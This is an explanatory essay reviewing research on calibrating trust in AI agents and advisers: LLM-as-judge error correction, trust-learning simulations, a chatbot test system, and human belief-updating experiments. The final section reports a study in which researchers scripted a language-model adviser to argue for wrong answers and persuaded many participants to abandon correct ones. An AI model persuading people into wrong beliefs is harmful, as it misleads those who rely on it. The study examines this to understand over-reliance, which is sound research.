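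None of the seven AI graders tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, passed the threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini passed on another test, AlpacaEval, so whether a grader is good enough also depends on the task.

Estimates of how often rare events occur are especially sensitive to small errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, and repeatedly redrew the rates at random so that the final intervals reflected the uncertainty in them.

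This precaution matters because 3 errors out of 94 could reflect a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the model called 5% of a large set similar, correcting for the observed error rate of about 3% would give a true figure of about 2%. But if the error rate were actually 1%, the true figure would be over 4%, and if it were 5% or more, every match could be a mistake.

The correction fails if the grader passes correct and incorrect work at the same rate, because the overall pass rate is then the same whatever the agent's accuracy. If the two rates are close, a small error in the overall pass rate causes a large error in the corrected accuracy. For example, if the grader passes 60% of correct work and 50% of incorrect work, an error of one point in the overall pass rate changes the corrected accuracy by ten points.

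Even when a grader's error rates have been measured well, they may differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader passed Qwen's correct answers 38 points more often than Qwen's incorrect ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points.

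Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the answers that people have checked and gives the grader less weight when its grades are less informative. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true difference, and its interval still excluded the true value.

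On maths questions, where the grader was better and the models were almost equal, PPI++ put the models within a point of each other, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore have people check a sample of each agent's work, even if that means paying for twice as many labels.

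## Simulations in which the true reliability is known

The designer of a simulation sets the agent's true reliability, so a researcher can check a trust estimate against it, which a manager can rarely do outside a simulation. The model in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), for example, gives each robot a reliability that the user enters, plus a small random variation. A researcher can withhold the robot's reliability from an estimation method, vary how much feedback the method gets, and measure how close its estimate is to the true value.

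Some researchers don't compare their trust estimates with the true reliability. They report how well the simulated team did its task, which can improve even when the estimates are poor.

### Sharing out a combined score

Klos and La Poutré designed their simulation with crisis management in mind, where information comes from many parties and feedback covers the operation as a whole. The simulation has 50 cells in a ring, each containing an agent and a yes-or-no fact. An agent must report the fact in its own cell and those in some neighbouring cells, using what it sees and what other agents tell it. It then learns p, the fraction of its report that was right, but not which parts were right.

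For each fact, the informants whose claim went into the report get p of a success and 1 − p of a failure, and those who claimed the opposite get the reverse. The Beta calculation uses a uniform prior and treats these fractions as ordinary counts. If informants disagree in the next round, the agent pools the evidence for each side and reports the claim with the higher forecast.

Suppose five informants each give the manager one fact about a contract, such as whether it renews automatically, and she learns that four of the facts were right but not which four. Each informant, including the one who was wrong, gets 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure, so all five forecasts rise from 0.5 to 1.8/3, or 0.60. If she had known which fact was wrong, the forecast would have been 0.67 for each of the four informants who were right and 0.33 for the one who was wrong.

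If a sixth informant had contradicted the wrong fact and the manager had ignored him, the rule would give him 0.2 of a success and 0.8 of a failure. His forecast would fall to 0.40, below that of the informant who misled her.

More rounds with the same five informants wouldn't help. If four are always right and one is always wrong, p is 0.8 in every round and all five forecasts approach 0.8. This is the same identifiability problem as before, with the same remedy of changing the partners.

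Suppose the manager draws her five informants at random each time from a large pool whose average accuracy is 0.7. When an informant with accuracy q takes part, the average score is (q + 4 × 0.7) / 5, which is 0.74 for an informant who is right 90% of the time and 0.66 for one who is right 50% of the time. Good informants therefore get higher forecasts, because the other four average 0.7 in either case.

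The difference between the two is only 0.08, a fifth of the true difference, so it takes more rounds to detect. Each informant would need to take part in roughly 35 rounds for a 95% chance that the better one has the higher average score. If the manager could see who was right, fewer than ten rounds would be enough.

Even after thousands of rounds, the forecasts would be about 0.74 and 0.66 instead of the true 0.90 and 0.50. They rank the informants correctly but estimate their reliability poorly. The manager could recover the true figures by multiplying each average score by five and subtracting four times the pool's average, although this would multiply any random error by five. Klos and La Poutré don't make this correction, and their agents need only the ranking to choose between claims.

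### How the simulated agents performed

Klos and La Poutré ran each version of the simulation 50 times and averaged the results. In the first versions, the facts never changed and each agent looked at them only once. When an agent had to report only the fact in its own cell, it received unambiguous feedback and settled on the right answer almost at once. Agents that chose answers at random, with probabilities proportional to their forecasts, were still improving slowly after 100 rounds.

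With three facts to report, an agent that could see only its own cell and had no contacts got about 67% right, the best expected score when it had to guess the other two. When it could hear from its two immediate neighbours, its score rose to about 95%, even though its only feedback was still the fraction it had got right. The score fell slightly when each agent could see three cells, because their observations conflicted more often, and it fell further when agents had more contacts.

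These scores show that agents can learn from combined feedback, but the agents may have learned the answers to a few fixed questions without learning much about which informants were reliable. With a single yes-or-no fact, a score of zero reveals the right answer, so even an agent that misread the fact will get it right from then on. With three facts, an agent can switch between conflicting claims until its score improves.

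Performance fell sharply when agents passed on their revised opinions instead of their original observations. An informant's claims then changed from round to round, so its past record was less useful for judging its next claim.

The versions with a changing environment are a better test. In one, a randomly chosen fact changed every round while the agents kept using their first observations. Performance rose quickly, then fell and levelled off at around 60% in most versions. After about 30 rounds, agents that could see all three of their own facts and had no contacts did better than agents with contacts, because the contacts' outdated reports had become noise.

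In the other, the agents looked again every round, so an informant's accuracy mattered more than any single claim. Agents that saw one cell and had no contacts stayed near 67%, and having contacts helped. But among agents that saw three cells, those with four contacts did worse than those with two. Klos and La Poutré conclude that the right amount of information depends on how fast the environment changes.

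They claim in their abstract that the simulations show the system can track agents' actual capabilities, but the graphs plot only the share of facts that agents reported correctly. The simulation contained every agent's true error rate, so they could have tested the claim directly by plotting the trust estimates against those rates.

### Learning when to follow a person or an AI

Henrique and Santos used recorded human decisions instead of simulated ones. They knew the correct answers, so they could replay the decisions and calculate what a different choice would have earned. The learning algorithms behind their trust indicator are called contextual bandits because they also take the details of each case into account.

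For each case, the algorithm receives the case details, the person's and the AI's opinions where the data include them, and the person's decision after seeing the AI's advice. It predicts the best answer, then labels each opinion "trust" if it matches the prediction and "distrust" if it doesn't. It does not estimate the AI's overall reliability.

They tried three algorithms on each of three datasets. In the first, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In the second, they estimated the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from videos. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the endoscopy results converted to the percentage of correct diagnoses.

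| Data | AI's advice | Person after advice | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, high-agreement group | 70 | 64 | 94 |
| Released defendants, standard advice | 60 | 58 | 68 |
| Endoscopy | 87 | 85 | 96 |

The reported gains of 10 to 38% are roughly the gains over the AI's advice. Over people's own final decisions, the best algorithm gained 14 to 51% in the main results. But a different algorithm was best on each dataset, so someone choosing one in advance could have done badly. The decision tree that did best on the defendant data got only 40% of the speed-dating predictions right.

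Part of the gain also seems to have little to do with trust. In one group from a later speed-dating experiment, the best algorithm made only about 11 mistakes in 1,958 predictions. The AI was right in exactly 17 of every 22 trials in all four groups of that experiment, as it would be if all participants had judged the same 22 profiles. If they did, the algorithm could learn the outcome for each profile once and reuse it for the other participants, just as the simulated agents could learn the answers to fixed questions.

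The algorithm received the result of every prediction, whereas participants in the speed-dating experiments in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) received either no information about the AI's performance or only an overall figure.

The scoring rule may explain the gain for the defendants, because it rewards extreme predictions over accurate estimates of risk. A prediction scored 100 points minus the distance between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counted as 0 if the defendant complied and 100 if not. The decision tree scored exactly 744,700 points in all 100 runs, even though each run shuffled the cases. An algorithm that predicted zero risk every time would produce this pattern if about 32% of defendants broke their terms. It would average 68 points, while someone who predicted a 30% risk each time, close to the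 true rate, would average 57, which is near what people actually scored.

Henrique and Santos measure miscalibrated trust as the reward a team loses compared with always making the best decision. For the endoscopists, who earned a point for each correct diagnosis and lost one for each wrong one, this loss was 2,640 points with the AI's advice. The best algorithm would have reduced it to 761. But a team can also lose points because both the person and the AI were wrong, and the measure counts this as misplaced trust.

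They state their main assumption, that the reward for each decision is visible immediately and accurately. They suggest using intermediate signals when it isn't, and training on older or simulated data before the first real decisions. They did not test either remedy or show the indicator to anyone making decisions.

### Paying for advice

If outcomes are missing, a learner may be able to give something up in exchange for information. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) simulated a software agent that gets suggestions from an adviser whose reliability it doesn't know. The agent treats this reliability as a hidden part of the situation, and uses Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs about the adviser and the outside world together.

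An adviser's quality is a number, λ, and the learner considers five possible values: 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The adviser suggests an action with probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's value. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with λ = 5, the adviser suggests the best action more than 99% of the time.

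Suppose the learner knows those three values and assigns equal probability to the adviser having λ = 0 or λ = 5. The probability of λ = 5 rises to about 0.75 if the adviser suggests the best action and falls almost to zero if it suggests the worst. The learner needs no record of successes and failures, because it can compare the suggestion with the values it already knows.

The learner usually doesn't know the values for certain, so a strange suggestion could mean that the adviser is unreliable or that it noticed something the learner missed. The joint calculation divides the evidence between these explanations according to how probable each was beforehand.

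Asmar and Kochenderfer used two standard test problems. In Tag, a robot chases a moving target that it usually can't see. In RockSample, a rover collects valuable rocks using an imperfect sensor. When suggestions carried no penalty and came at every step, the learner scored almost as well as one that had been told the adviser's true quality. In Tag, with an adviser of quality 1, it scored −8.0 (scores closer to zero are better), compared with −10.7 without advice and as low as −13.7 for a learner that didn't model the adviser's reliability.

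They then made the learner ask for each suggestion. In Tag, the robot has to stand still while it asks, and the target keeps moving. The table gives the average score per chase, with the number of requests in brackets.

| Adviser's quality (λ) | Never asks | Assumes λ = 5 | Learns the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | −10.8 | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.3 (0.3) |
| 1 | −10.8 | −11.7 (9.2) | −11.0 (5.3) |
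| 2 | −10.8 | −9.4 (5.7) | −9.1 (4.5) |
| 10 | −10.8 | −7.1 (3.2) | −7.1 (3.0) |

With a random adviser, the adaptive learner soon stopped asking and lost only half a point from testing the adviser. A learner that wrongly assumed the adviser was good kept asking and lost more than four points. Testing an adviser therefore loses few points if the learner can stop asking, although with an adviser of quality 1 the learner would still have done slightly better by never asking.

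In RockSample, by contrast, the adaptive learner never asked for advice, even when the adviser was excellent. Each request lowered the score by one point. A learner that assumed the adviser was good asked two or three times per run and scored 11.8 with the best adviser, compared with 10.2 without advice. With a random adviser, it scored only 3.2. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe not asking as rational given this penalty and the learner's starting beliefs.

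This may be right for a single run, but a learner that never asks can't discover a good adviser. This is the hot stove effect, except that the learner avoids the adviser without having a bad experience first. If it expected to work with the same adviser for hundreds of runs, it might soon recover the few points it spent on testing. Similarly, a second opinion on the manager's contracts can make up for missing outcomes only if she is willing to pay for it before she knows whether the adviser is any good.

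Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested a learner that allowed for a 5% chance at every step that the adviser's quality had changed. When suggestions came at every step, it recovered faster after a good adviser turned bad. When it could request only one suggestion per chase, it forgot too quickly. A chase lasted about 32 steps, after which only about an eighth of what it had learned from one suggestion remained. Its estimate of the adviser's quality therefore stayed close to 3.6, the average of the five possible values, regardless of the true quality. The rate of forgetting has to match both how often feedback arrives and how often the adviser changes.

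### A test system with real users

*CRiDiT* is a working test system, not a simulation. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, while software estimated how far they trusted it and how trustworthy it was. The logs cover 144 steps. Without the participants' knowledge, an observer planted faults in some answers and prompted the chatbot to correct or explain others. The researchers therefore knew about the planted faults, but not the chatbot's true reliability.

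The observer also supplied the evidence for the trustworthiness estimate. Before the participant saw the answer, the observer marked an event as good or bad and rated its severity. The developers chose the formula that turns these marks into numbers because it gave plausible results in a pilot. The estimate therefore reflects the observer's opinions rather than how often the chatbot was right.

Every session started with a reliability estimate of 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the system classed all 15 as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it, although nobody knew how well the chatbot would do these tasks. The developers now recommend starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or giving no verdict until there is enough evidence.

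In one legal session, a planted fault lowered the estimate from 0.925 to 0.730, and a second lowered it to 0.492. The observer then prompted a correction, and the estimate returned to 0.730, its value before the second fault. In the Beta calculation, a prior with a mean of 0.925 and a strength of 4 would fall to 0.74 after one failure, and to 0.67 after a second failure and then a success. Even 0.67 may be too high, because the chatbot made the correction only when prompted.

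The logs also contain ambiguous and missing feedback. Some participants wrote faulty prompts, and the system counted the resulting poor answers against the chatbot. If a participant noticed a fault that the observer had not marked, the estimate didn't change, so a sensible change in the participant's trust could look like poor calibration.

The software flagged a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness on 103 of the 144 steps, but some of these mismatches came from the order in which it recorded events. It lowered its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness as soon as the observer marked a fault, but recorded the participant's reaction one step later. A participant who hadn't yet seen the faulty answer could therefore appear to trust the chatbot too much.

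On all six occasions when the system judged that a participant trusted the chatbot too much, corrections narrowed the gap between estimated trust and the chatbot's score, mainly because each correction raised the score. Participants' estimated trust rose on three of the six, when it should have fallen. The observer also chose when to step in, so the logs aren't enough to establish whether corrections improve calibration.

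### What the designers choose

Researchers write the rules of a simulation, so a method may do well partly because its assumptions match those rules. In Klos and La Poutré's simulation, an agent misreads a fact with probability 1 − e^(−α(d + 1)), where d is the distance in cells and α varies from place to place between 0.05 and 0.45. An agent is therefore wrong between 5% and 36% of the time about a fact in its own cell, and between 10% and 59% of the time about a fact one cell away. If α is spread evenly over its range, about a quarter of the agents do worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no fact one cell away. Few human or AI informants seem likely to behave like this.

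The agents in that simulation also make mistakes independently, whereas AI models often make the same mistakes, as the experiments with AI judges showed. The rule would count three informants who always make the same mistakes as three separate pieces of evidence. Simulations with independent errors therefore probably overstate how useful it is to combine answers.

Separating good informants from bad ones also depends on giving them a similar mix of easy and difficult contracts. Suppose the manager uses her best informant only for difficult contracts, where he is right 80% of the time and the other four average 50%. The average score in his rounds is 0.56. A weaker informant works only on easy contracts, where he is right 60% of the time and the other four average 90%, so the average score in his rounds is 0.84. The combined-score rule would rank the weaker informant higher, and more rounds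 would only make the manager more confident in that ranking.

Designers also decide which outcomes the method receives. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which studies networks of AI agents, includes a version with sparse feedback in which agents update their trust on a random 20% of questions. Because those questions are chosen at random, they are still a fair sample of all the questions. Random gaps don't reproduce the harder problem of a manager who hears mainly about failures, or only about the work she chose to delegate.

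Deliberately breaking a method's assumptions can make a simulation more informative. Asmar and Kochenderfer did this in Tag with an adviser that didn't follow their formula. Its only advice was a direction, which it gave when the target was near certain walls and the robot was not. The adaptive learners still scored about −7.4, much better than the −10.8 without advice. But this adviser was limited rather than misleading, and a learner that simply assumed λ = 5 did almost as well, at −7.5. An adviser that was usually right but wrong in the cases where bad advice does the most harm would have been a harder test.

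A failure in a simulation is often more informative than a success. If a method can't find a good adviser even when its model of the adviser is exactly right, as in RockSample, there is little reason to expect it to do better in an office with the same costs and starting beliefs. After a success, someone still has to check whether real mistakes and feedback resemble the simulated ones.

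## Experiments in which people see every outcome

The simulations tested formulas but can't show whether people's own forecasts follow an agent's record. To find out, researchers give people complete and accurate feedback and ask for a new forecast after every task. If the forecasts still differ from the computed estimate, missing or ambiguous feedback can't be the reason.

### Half the expected change

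The most direct test is in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the experiment, 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI assistant to find errors in sentences, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to get three of ten grammar tasks right, six of ten travel tasks and nine of ten picture questions. Participants did the three sets in random order.

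For each task, the participant either answered it herself or let the AI answer. She then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if she had answered the task herself, so she kept getting feedback on the AI when she distrusted it, unlike in the hot stove effect. Finally, she rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers needed the strength of each participant's prior to compute what these forecasts should have been. Before each set, they asked participants for a starting forecast and for the forecasts they would give if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. In the Beta calculation, those last two forecasts differ by 1 / (S + 1), where S is the prior strength. If someone starts at 60% and expects to move up to 64% or down to 54%, the difference is 0.10, so S is 9 and the prior counts as much as nine observed tasks.

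Participants moved their forecasts in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as their own answers implied. The person who starts at 60 would on average drop to 57 after seeing the AI fail, instead of 54. The ratio of actual to expected change was 0.52 when the researchers kept only the answers that passed their strictest consistency checks, which left fewer than half of the forecasts, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules.

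Psychologists have reported this pattern, which they call conservatism, since the 1960s. But the result here depends on the hypothetical answers. A drop from 60 to 57 is exactly right under Bayes' theorem for someone whose prior carries as much weight as 19 observed tasks. Participants may have reacted too little, or they may have misjudged how firmly they held their first opinion.

The difference adds up over ten tasks. With a starting forecast of 0.60 and a prior strength of nine, the calculation gives 0.76 after the picture questions and 0.44 after the grammar tasks. Someone who moved half as far would end at 0.68 and 0.52. She would rate the AI 16 points better at pictures than at grammar, whereas the calculation gives 32 points and the true difference is 60. Even someone who followed the calculation exactly would see only about half of the true difference, because ten tasks are too few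 to overcome the prior.

### Expectations that carry over

Participants who finished one set with a forecast ten points higher than others' started the next set three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because their benchmark starts completely fresh for each kind of task. That seems too strict, since an AI that misreads sentences may also misread itineraries. The manager used her agent's record on other documents as a weak prior for leases for the same reason. Participants had no way of knowing that, in this experiment, the previous set was a poor guide to the next.

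It is also unclear how much of the carryover came from experience with the AI, because some people expect more of machines to begin with. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general tendency to trust automation started with forecasts about eight points higher. Someone with a strong tendency to trust automation would finish one set and start the next with high forecasts even if she had learned nothing from the experience.

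When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, a ten-point difference carried over as just 0.4 of a point, which could easily be chance. But this estimate is probably biased downwards, because a participant who happened to start her second set with a high forecast would also tend to finish it with one.

Better evidence comes from an analysis that used the AI's actual success rate in the previous set instead of participants' beliefs about it. Starting forecasts were about five points higher after a set with 90% success than after one with 30%. Differences in general optimism can't explain this, because the sets came in random order. But the AI was always worst at grammar, so something about the grammar tasks other than the low success rate might have lowered expectations.

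### From forecast to delegation

People delegated more when they expected the AI to be right, and less when they were more confident in their own ability. The researchers estimated that a forecast ten points higher multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2, so a participant with an even chance of delegating at a forecast of 50 would delegate about 63% of the time at a forecast of 80. Ten points more self-confidence multiplied the odds by about 0.86.

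Both effects fit the earlier rule that the manager should rely on the agent when its chance of being right is high enough compared with her own. But that rule implies a sudden switch at a threshold, while these estimates describe a gradual change. The change may look gradual partly because the estimates combine people with different thresholds.

Delegation also varied with the kind of task. At the same forecast, the odds of delegating were more than three times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions. That comparison didn't adjust for self-confidence, and people may have felt surer of their own grammar. Whatever the reason, a researcher who inferred forecasts from delegation alone would have concluded that participants expected far more of the AI on pictures, even when their stated forecasts were the same.

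### Forecasts that did not change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 forecasts and found that 67.3% were identical to the previous one. Only 23.6% had changed by five points or more. The average ratio of one half therefore does not mean that most participants made many small adjustments.

They then recalculated the ratio, which they call the updating slope, after leaving out more and more of the unchanged forecasts.

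| Forecasts included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All those with a benchmark | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Excluding sets best described as "no change" | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only sets with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only forecasts that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The slope in the last row is close to 1, the value that would match the Bayesian calculation. Biswas and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that people learn almost perfectly whenever they respond at all, because the analysis selects forecasts according to what it is meant to measure.

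Rounding can make this selection misleading. Suppose the calculated change is six points, everyone's private belief moves by three, and everyone reports to the nearest ten. If private beliefs are spread evenly, about 30% of reports will change by ten points and the rest won't change. The average change is three points, which correctly gives a slope of 0.5. Among the reports that changed, however, the slope is 10/6, or 1.67. An analyst who looked only at those reports would wrongly conclude that people overreact, even though everyone's private belief moved half as far as it should have.

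The same data could come from people who ignore most outcomes and respond fully to the rest, people who were tired, or people who didn't think a small change was worth entering. We can't tell which explanation is right from the slope of 0.949, which describes the reports that changed.

Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Some participants never changed a forecast after feedback in any of the 30 tasks. On average, the outcomes they saw were as far from their forecasts as other participants' outcomes were from theirs. Their forecasts missed the AI's actual success rate by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a set, while other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. If these people had been learning without showing it in their forecasts, their estimates should often have changed over ten outcomes by too much for rounding to hide.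 But they may have stopped paying attention to the forecast question rather than to the AI. Checking whether they changed how often they delegated would help to settle this.

Participants were most likely to change a forecast after a surprising outcome. When they did, they moved it about a fifth of the way towards the outcome, so a forecast of 70 would drop by roughly 13 points after a failure. They were also slightly more likely to change a forecast after a failure than after an equally surprising success.

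The researchers also tested which of 13 learning rules best reproduced each set of ten forecasts. "No change" fit best in 233 of the 656 sets they could classify. A rule with different learning rates for good and bad news fit best in 171, and the standard Bayesian calculation in only six. The comparison penalises rules with adjustable settings, but neither "no change" nor the standard calculation has any, so the penalty doesn't explain the gap between those two.

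These results describe the whole group better than they describe any one person. When the researchers simulated people who followed a known rule, their method correctly identified the "no change" rule 60% of the time and the good-and-bad-news rule 40% of the time. For several other rules, it was right 16% of the time or less.

### When failures count for more

Other researchers have used the Beta calculation to describe trust, giving each person their own weights for successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Guo and Yang, uses data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' images for threats. The drones also gave threat alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each participant rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

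The ordinary calculation adds 1 to the count of successes or failures after each outcome. Here, a success adds w to the success count and a failure adds v to the failure count, and the researchers choose the w and v that best reproduce each person's ratings. For most participants, v was larger than w.

If the drones' true reliability is r, predicted trust eventually settles at:

r × w / (r × w + (1 − r) × v)

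This equals r only when w and v are the same (or when the drones always succeed or always fail). With w = 20 and v = 50, values that Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust settles at 0.78 for drones that are right 90% of the time and at 0.48 for drones that are right 70% of the time. In both cases, further feedback makes the person more certain of the wrong figure.

Even with equal weights, the calculation would not show how much people should trust the system. If both weights were 20, the estimate of someone with a uniform prior would rise from 0.50 to 0.95 after one success, which justifies only 0.67. The formula has the same form as the manager's, but its weights come from what people reported, not from the rules of probability.

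The model predicted those reports well. After learning from a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, it had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. These errors measure the distance between predicted and reported trust, so a model could have zero error for a person whose trust was badly misplaced.

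People who gave failures more weight may still have judged the drones' reliability accurately. The model predicts participants' trust ratings, which were separate from their reliability ratings. Someone could know that a drone is right 90% of the time and still rate her trust at 0.78, because a missed threat matters more to her than a correct alert.

The researchers sorted participants into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" rose and fell with the drones' performance and then settled, the trust of "oscillators" kept swinging, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. The name "Bayesian decision makers" is misleading because it requires only that trust settles, and a person who weights successes and failures unequally settles at the wrong level of trust.

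### When reliability changes without warning

The Beta calculation weights old and recent outcomes equally, but people generally don't. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave more weight to recent outcomes, and participants' forecasts still hadn't fully adjusted to the agent's reliability by the end.

In three experiments of this kind, students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. They learned whether each piece of advice was right and then forecast the next. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed partway through without warning. When psychologists fitted several learning rules to the forecasts of 240 students, the most successful was a version of the delta rule:

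new forecast = old forecast + k × (outcome − old forecast)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k is the learning rate. With k = 0.1, a forecast of 0.80 rises to 0.82 after a success and falls to 0.72 after a failure. A k of 0.1 works much like the forgetting factor of 0.9 described earlier. The best-fitting version keeps both a slow and a fast forecast, and switches to the fast one when recent outcomes have been very surprising.

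In one condition, the adviser was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, then 30% of the time for the next 40. Someone whose forecast was 0.90 before the drop, and who used k = 0.1, would be at about 0.51 ten ships later and 0.31 after 40. Someone who used the ordinary Beta calculation with a uniform prior would still be at 0.77 after ten ships and 0.60 after 40.

The delta rule does worse than the ordinary calculation when the adviser's accuracy doesn't change. If the adviser is always right 75% of the time, a forecast with k = 0.1 keeps fluctuating, typically about ten points from the true rate, however long the person works with the adviser. After 160 ships, the ordinary calculation would typically be within about three points. Giving extra weight to recent outcomes is therefore sensible only if the agent might change. A manager whose AI agent gets an unannounced update may forecast better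 by doing this, as the students did, than by using the ordinary calculation.

The rule that best described learning varied widely from student to student, so a system that used one rule for everyone would predict some students badly.

### Supervisors of a robot swarm

A person who sees every outcome may still be unable to tell what caused it. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching a 50 km by 50 km region for 30 survivors. Supervisors could see each survivor the robots found and reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If a supervisor made no report for 45 seconds, the simulation paused.

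The supervisors also chose how widely the robots spread out. A wide formation moved faster, but at least two robots had to pass within 2 km of a survivor to become more confident of a detection, so a narrow formation missed fewer people. A disappointing search could therefore result from the supervisor's choice of formation. The rate of finds would also tend to fall as fewer survivors remained, even if the robots searched as well as before. The study had no true reliability figure to compare with trust, so it can't show whose trust was justified.

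The researchers sorted supervisors by how much of their earlier trust persisted from moment to moment, during good spells and during poor ones. They called 59.2% of them "ambivalent", 32.6% "pessimistic" and 8.2% "optimistic", which corresponds to 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 of the 51. Pessimists lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, optimists did the reverse, and the ambivalent group's trust persisted about equally in both kinds of spell.

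The group labels simplify the results. In the equation for the ambivalent group, a poor spell lowered trust nearly three times as much as an equally good spell raised it. For the pessimists, the direct effect of performance was negative, so finding survivors faster would slightly lower their trust. A real supervisor is unlikely to respond like that, and the equation may have been fitted to changes in trust that had little to do with the rate of finds.

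People may also change category. Williams and colleagues fitted their equations to one session and tested them on the next. For pessimists and optimists, the worst prediction from the group's equation was better than the worst from equations fitted to individuals. The researchers attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions. If so, a manager can't tell from one session which kind of supervisor she has.

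### From the laboratory to the office

In all of these experiments, people received the outcomes without looking for them. The office manager has to read the contract to find out whether the summary was right, which takes the hour she hoped to save. The experiments measure how people use feedback once they have it, but not how much they would seek.

The outcomes were also unusually clear. Biswas and colleagues built each travel problem to have exactly one correct itinerary, whereas a real traveller might be happy with several. Participants had to accept the AI's whole answer or do the task themselves, while a manager can correct a draft. The researchers defend instant feedback by pointing out that some real tools provide it, as when a programmer runs AI-written code. This defence holds for code that crashes, but code can also run without crashing and give the wrong result.

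These simplifications let researchers establish causes. Because they controlled the AI's success rate, they can rule out hidden failures or a faulty grader as the reason people responded slowly. Feedback is poorer at work, but people may not do even worse there, because they can have more reason to keep track. Participants in the three-task experiment could earn a bonus of at most £3, while a manager might lose a client.

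Ten tasks are also too few to show whether people learn slowly or stop short of the right answer. Suppose the manager starts with a forecast of 0.60 and a prior strength of nine, and the agent is right 90% of the time. She might learn slowly by counting every outcome as half an outcome, or stop short by always staying halfway between her first opinion and the calculated forecast. Both habits would look like conservatism in an experiment.

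| Tasks seen | Full calculation | Each outcome counts half | Always halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

After ten tasks, the two habits give forecasts only three points apart, which rounding could hide. After a thousand, the first habit gives a forecast within a point of the right figure, but the second gives one that is still 15 points too low. With the earlier threshold of 0.857 for relying on the agent, the manager with the first habit would eventually start using it, but the manager with the second never would, even though she had seen all its successes.

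## Experiments in which outcomes are withheld, delayed or seen selectively

Participants who saw every outcome moved their forecasts in the right direction, though often too little. Most people who use an AI system at work get much less feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with preregistered hypotheses, on what happens when people get no feedback.

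### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

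Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and in the second, 128 students never learned it. In both, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and left out the half-right adviser. Its fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. About half of these students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint stating an answer.

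The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure, conversation | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure, conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
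| Sure and correct, conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Sure and correct, hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Sure and correct, hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

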